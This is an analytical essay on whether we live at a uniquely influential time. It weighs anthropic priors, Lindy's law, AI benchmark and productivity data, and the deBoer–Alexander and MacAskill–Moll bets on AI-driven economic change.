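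Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that MacAskill had misidentified the coincidence. If humanity has a vast future, it is astonishing that we live so near its beginning. Given that we do, our unusual influence is not very surprising, because a small population on one planet is easier to destroy or redirect than a civilisation spread over many stars.

A commenter on Shlegeris's post showed how much difference this makes by comparing the 10 billion most influential people ever with the 100 billion earliest. If 30% of the influential people live early, then 3 billion of the 100 billion early people are influential, or 3%, no matter how many trillions come later. For the million most influential, the same calculation gives only three in a million, but a million people are a small part of any modern generation. The vast future therefore makes it improbable that we are early, but once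 we accept that we are, its size is little evidence about whether our century is the hinge.

MacAskill accepted that being early called for an enormous update, though a smaller one than Ord wanted. He argued that if being early mattered most, a hunter-gatherer could have done more good than we can, which he found implausible. In the original post, he had already given a 0.1% to 1% chance that we live at the most influential time, and called that range made-up and unstable.

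The philosopher Andreas Mogensen criticized both of MacAskill's arguments in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). He pointed out that Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity might die out, whereas MacAskill's definition assumes that it survives. If we are unsure how many people will follow, we have to work out the prior for each possible number and average the results. MacAskill's prior is tiny because he assumes from the outset that the number is huge. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000, about 13 trillion times as high as one in a million trillion.

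When another critic made the same point online, MacAskill replied that he was deliberately considering only futures with huge populations, because those matter to someone trying to improve the long run. The critic answered that a generation that fails to prevent extinction may still have had the power to create a huge future. This answer is convincing, because MacAskill's restriction excludes the futures in which humanity dies out soon, and the possibility of those futures is the main reason for thinking that people now might be influential.

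Mogensen also found the inductive argument unclear about what counts as investment. MacAskill counts the time someone spends recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. Even if direct spending does more good with each century, investing might improve at the same rate, and then the trend would give no reason to wait. This criticism doesn't affect the point about knowledge, but it makes the advice to save for later much weaker.

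MacAskill has since changed his mind about much of this. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said he had been informally comparing two ways of predicting the future. One starts from the assumption that we are unlikely to live at a crucial moment and that broad trends will continue. The other starts from the details of how things work, and he thought it had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and he called the next five or ten years "a special time" because AI can go from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once.

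He admitted that he wished he had kept score more formally, and that expert forecasters with strong track records do not share many of his views. An informal tally is easy to bias because striking successes are easier to remember. He changed his view because of what he had seen since making the old calculation, and did not say he had found a mistake in it.

### Does any of this count against a singularity?

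Alexander claimed that anthropic reasoning, done properly, does not count against a singularity or transhumanism in general, and may even slightly favour both. He is right about the singularity as he defined it. An economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution could happen whether 120 billion or 120 trillion people ever live, so our birth rank is almost no evidence for or against it.

His wider claim is too strong. Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, hope for enormous populations living among the stars or inside computers. If those future minds belong in our reference class, SSA counts heavily against such a future, by a factor of a thousand in the example above. SIA removes the penalty, but its defenders must then answer the presumptuous philosopher objection. Alexander pointed out that Bostrom, the leading expert on anthropics, also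 helped found the modern singularity movement, but this doesn't settle which rule is correct.

The gap in Alexander's argument doesn't help deBoer much. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) makes a vast future less likely only by making an early end to humanity more likely, and if it were about to end, we would be living at a very special time.

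## Does the evidence about AI outweigh a low prior?

DeBoer's rule allows extraordinary evidence to override the prior, but he never said how strong that evidence would have to be. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

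| Where the prior comes from | Prior | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBoer's share of 300,000 years | 0.033% | 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Two revolutions, counted by years | 0.07% | 1,400 | 13,000 |
| Two revolutions, counted by people | 13.5% | 6.4 | 58 |
| Two revolutions, counted by TFP | 28% | 2.6 | 23 |

The top row is about living at the single most important time, and the others are about living through a change as large as farming or industry. For the bottom row, evidence no stronger than MacAskill's barely significant medical trial, which multiplies the odds by about three, would make the odds better than even.

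Ordinary observations often have likelihood ratios in the thousands. Alexander's newborn starts with a 0.05% chance of being in Los Angeles, or odds of about 1 to 2,000. Suppose that one in ten maternity wards in Los Angeles overlooks the Hollywood sign, and that one in ten million wards elsewhere overlooks a convincing replica. Seeing the sign is then a million times more probable in Los Angeles than elsewhere, which raises the odds to 500 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 99.8%.

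The sign is strong evidence because hardly any other city has one. Excited experts, heavy investment and impressive demonstrations are weaker evidence of a coming revolution, because they have also accompanied technologies that changed much less than people hoped. How much weaker they are depends on how often no revolution follows them, and deBoer's later writing is mostly about that.

### The record of failed predictions

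In his 2025 essay *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer dropped the arithmetic about years. He instead used predictions of imminent transformation as his reference class, and called such predictions a constant of human life. He listed Christian and Muslim beliefs about the end of the age, the Māori movement Pai Mārire, and the Jacobins, who expected the French Revolution to bring a reign of virtue. He also cited a Xhosa girl who promised that slaughtering the community's cattle would drive out the British. Her prophecy led to a famine. He argued that people who expect AI to be the exception must think they are smarter than everyone who made the same mistake before.

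His modern example is the Human Genome Project. He remembers very clever people expecting it to transform medicine and perhaps end death. In a February 2026 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he recalled a distinguished geneticist telling his high school class in 1998 that the project would eliminate the job of doctor within ten years.

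DeBoer explained the pattern with "twin pillars". One is the tendency to think our own time is special, which he had described in 2024, and the other is widespread dissatisfaction with modern life. He thought people who predict an AI revolution are really asking for release from commuting, student loans, illness and death.

An essay in The Motte's discussion thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025* (2025) objected to this part of the argument as Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. If you tell a friend that you have €2,000 in the bank, someone has to check the account to find out whether that is true, and speculating about your embarrassment over money won't help. The essayist shared deBoer's doubts about the timing of advanced AI, agreed that wishful thinking was probably at work, and acknowledged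 that he also argued from facts. But even if every enthusiast were afraid of death, their fear would not be evidence about what AI will do.

The objection is right, but deBoer's point about psychology still removes some of the evidence for a revolution. If people would predict a revolution whether or not one was coming, their predictions have a likelihood ratio close to one, and we should ignore them. This isn't evidence against a revolution, and it doesn't affect evidence that is independent of people's hopes, such as a model's test scores.

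The long record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because we should expect one whether Alexander or deBoer is right. If Alexander is right that an 80-year life has a 30% chance of containing a great change, the chance for any one decade is about 4%, and predictions that the change will come in the next decade will be wrong about 96% of the time. If deBoer is right, they will nearly always be wrong. DeBoer's list also consists mostly of religious and political movements. A fair record of what people have expected from technology would include his own examples of real transformation, such as cars and electrification.

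The record gives good reason to distrust precise dates, and AI forecasters have had to move theirs. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Alexander worked on. Alexander (2026) reported in *Links For February 2026* that the group had pushed most of its dates back by three to five years. It now thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, was most likely to arrive in the early 2030s. A sceptic writing in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compared such delays to Elon Musk's habit of postponing deadlines. The sceptic granted that moving a date isn't inherently wrong, but saw no easy way to tell a reasonable adjustment from the same mistake made repeatedly.

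### Lindy's law

In May 2026, Alexander used Copernican reasoning himself, but to predict continued change. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* answers people who respond to charts of AI progress by pointing out that every exponential curve eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out. Alexander agreed, but asked when the flattening would come. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued year after year. In early 2026, a team from Wharton, the American business school, fitted a flattening curve to AI capabilities, and the next model released was well above it. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong. He also gave one where the curve did flatten, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h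 since engineers reached the limits of the last technology anyone would pay for.

Alexander proposed using Lindy's law for a process that nobody understands. This rule of thumb predicts that the process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Similarly, you shouldn't expect a geyser to erupt in the next hour if a sign says it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but you should think an eruption fairly likely if the sign says ten minutes ago. Alexander dated the present AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

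This law is Gott's rule under another name, and it has the same weaknesses. Caves objected that the rule suits only things with no known time scale, and AI has some known time scales. For example, Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028. He offered the law only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box, and he wondered what the statistical distribution behind his 22% could mean for AI.

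The answer also depends on when the trend began. The chance falls to 18% if the trend began with GPT-1, an early language model that Alexander dates to 2017, and rises to a little over half if it began with the first "reasoning" models, which OpenAI released in late 2024.

A bigger problem is that Lindy's law supports deBoer equally well. The slow growth he dates from 1970 had lasted 56 years by 2026, so the law puts the chance of its ending within the next ten years at 10/66, or 15%. The law therefore implies both that AI will keep improving and that the economy will keep growing slowly. Those forecasts conflict only if better AI soon brings much faster growth, and we can't determine whether it will from the age of a trend.

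### Capability and output

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show a similar split. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index*, the October 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues that introduced the test, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its AI model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

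American productivity showed little response over roughly the same period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. According to TBPN Digest, deBoer was already cautious in February about a figure of 2.7% for 2025, because companies that cut jobs would rather credit AI than admit to bad planning.

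The first result counts heavily against one part of deBoer's 2025 essay. In a footnote, he described, only as a plausible scenario, a future in which chatbots level off and remain entertaining but "rarely indispensable", and people check all the chatbots' work. An agent that matches professionals on two-fifths of freelance projects is well beyond the improved autocomplete he had in mind. The productivity figure fits the rest of his scenario, in which companies adopt the technology slowly and regulators and courts slow it further.

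Nobody knows the right likelihood ratios for these results, but invented ones can show how much the prior matters. Suppose the jump on the Remote Labor Index is five times as probable if a revolution is coming within a lifetime as if none is, and the ordinary productivity figures are 0.8 times as probable. Together they multiply the odds of a revolution by four. The 28% prior rises to 61% and the 13.5% prior to 38%, but the 0.07% prior rises only to about 0.3%. Evidence of this strength makes a revolution about as likely as not under either of the more defensible priors, but leaves it very unlikely under the prior based on calendar years.

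The ordinary productivity figures count only slightly against a revolution within a lifetime, because such a revolution could easily have left no trace yet. DeBoer's test of a real transformation is whether we can see it, and he demands, "Show me. Show me!" His examples are good. Anyone who stood on a hill above a town at night, before and after it got electric light, could see the difference. But by his own account, cars took up to a quarter of a century after reaching the mass market to remake the American landscape, and ChatGPT was only four years old in late 2026. We can use his test to check whether a revolution has happened, but not whether one is on the way. The productivity figures count much more heavily against a revolution by 2029.

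### DeBoer's wager

DeBoer next challenged people who expect change that soon. In February 2026, he offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would "not meaningfully disrupt the economy in the next three years", as quoted by a reader on Astral Codex Ten. He chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, whereas people can keep redefining AGI or the singularity. *zeshen's Shortform* reproduces the bet's 17 conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. The table shows six of them, with the odds bettors gave each in *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold.

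| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| Employment in professional and business services has fallen by no more than 35% | 87% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026 | 86% |
| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by no more than 45% | 85% |
| Productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years | 78% |
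| No official occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

The limits are very wide. GDP would have to grow by more than 10% a year to reach its limit, and at the latest rate productivity would rise by about 6% in three years, well short of its 20% limit. DeBoer defended the 18% limit for unemployment in a comment on Kling, in *AI and the Economy*. He wrote that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had struggled to find limits that some other catastrophe wouldn't break.

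DeBoer could still lose in an otherwise normal economy, because the wager sets no minimum size for an occupational category. If small occupations count, the collapse of one, such as translators, could be enough. The economist Arnold Kling, zeshen and several Manifold users all raised this concern. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, though he expected many or all of the limits to break within six to eight years. His estimate was close to the 61% in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* If the 17 conditions were independent, their separate odds would multiply to only 8%, so bettors must expect the conditions to hold or fail together.

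Alexander declined the three-year bet. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply that his median date for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that large economic effects might take a few more years. He offered to make the same bet for 2036. DeBoer considered this a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making an extravagant claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

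The charge fits some people better than Alexander. In the same week, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Anyone who believes that should have been eager to bet against deBoer. Alexander says he had given only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as *AI 2027* described.

### Could a bet separate the two views?

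Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) gives forecasts detailed enough to check against the wager. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His single most likely date was 2031, which is earlier than the median because his distribution has a long tail of late dates. That tail is partly a concession to arguments like deBoer's, since he gave some weight to the possibility that he is wrong about everything and to what he called the "Nothing Ever Happens heuristic".

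His case for the earlier dates is that AI can already answer questions harder than most knowledge work requires. Its remaining faults are that it gets confused, shows little initiative and makes things up. He thinks these faults are shrinking about as fast as the tasks AI can complete are getting longer. AGI could come sooner if AI improves itself, or later if computing power runs short or AI can't keep learning on the job.

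Alexander also estimated a "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of these jobs and AI that does half of them. He gave a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He compared AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through workplaces after it became invaluable for most jobs.

On these numbers, the three-year wager would have settled very little, because a normal economy in February 2029 would be almost as probable on Alexander's view as on deBoer's. The simplest way for AI to be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 is for AGI to arrive by 2027 and for AI to reach that share less than three years later. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 25% of 25%, or about 6%, and the wager ends almost two years before that deadline. Some of deBoer's limits would be broken well before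 AI did half of all knowledge work, but Alexander should still have expected him to win unless something other than AI intervened.

The ten-year version would be a better test, though a lopsided one. Interpolating between Alexander's estimates gives roughly a 20% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by early 2036. If deBoer's figure were 1%, this happening would favour Alexander by 20 to 1, while it not happening would favour deBoer by only 99 to 80. Even 2036 may be too early to judge, because in Alexander's most likely scenario AI doesn't take over more than half of jobs until the late 2030s.

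Some readers of Alexander's forecasts looked for a test that would come sooner than deBoer's conditions. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked whether anyone would bet that employment in knowledge-based fields would fall 5% by the end of 2027. Another expected the decline to start slowly and thought 10% by 2030 was more reasonable. However, an ordinary recession could also cause declines of that size.

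### The growth bet

In August 2026, MacAskill and two others made a bet about economic growth with the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Moll (2026) recorded the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. MacAskill's side wins if real American GDP per person rises at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound after a recession won't qualify. The population figure excludes AI systems, even if official statistics one day include them.

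MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, so in simple money terms MacAskill's side should think fast growth is more likely than that, and the other side should think it less likely. MacAskill's side may need a probability well above 20%, because the winnings are worth less if everyone is quickly getting richer. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sided with Moll but regarded the disagreement as genuine.

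Growth of 15% a year would double incomes in five years. The American economy last grew that fast during the Second World War. Such growth now would be strong evidence of a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, although growth in Hanson's next era would be far faster. But Moll could win even if Alexander is right, because Alexander expects growth to take off only in the late 2030s and early 2040s.
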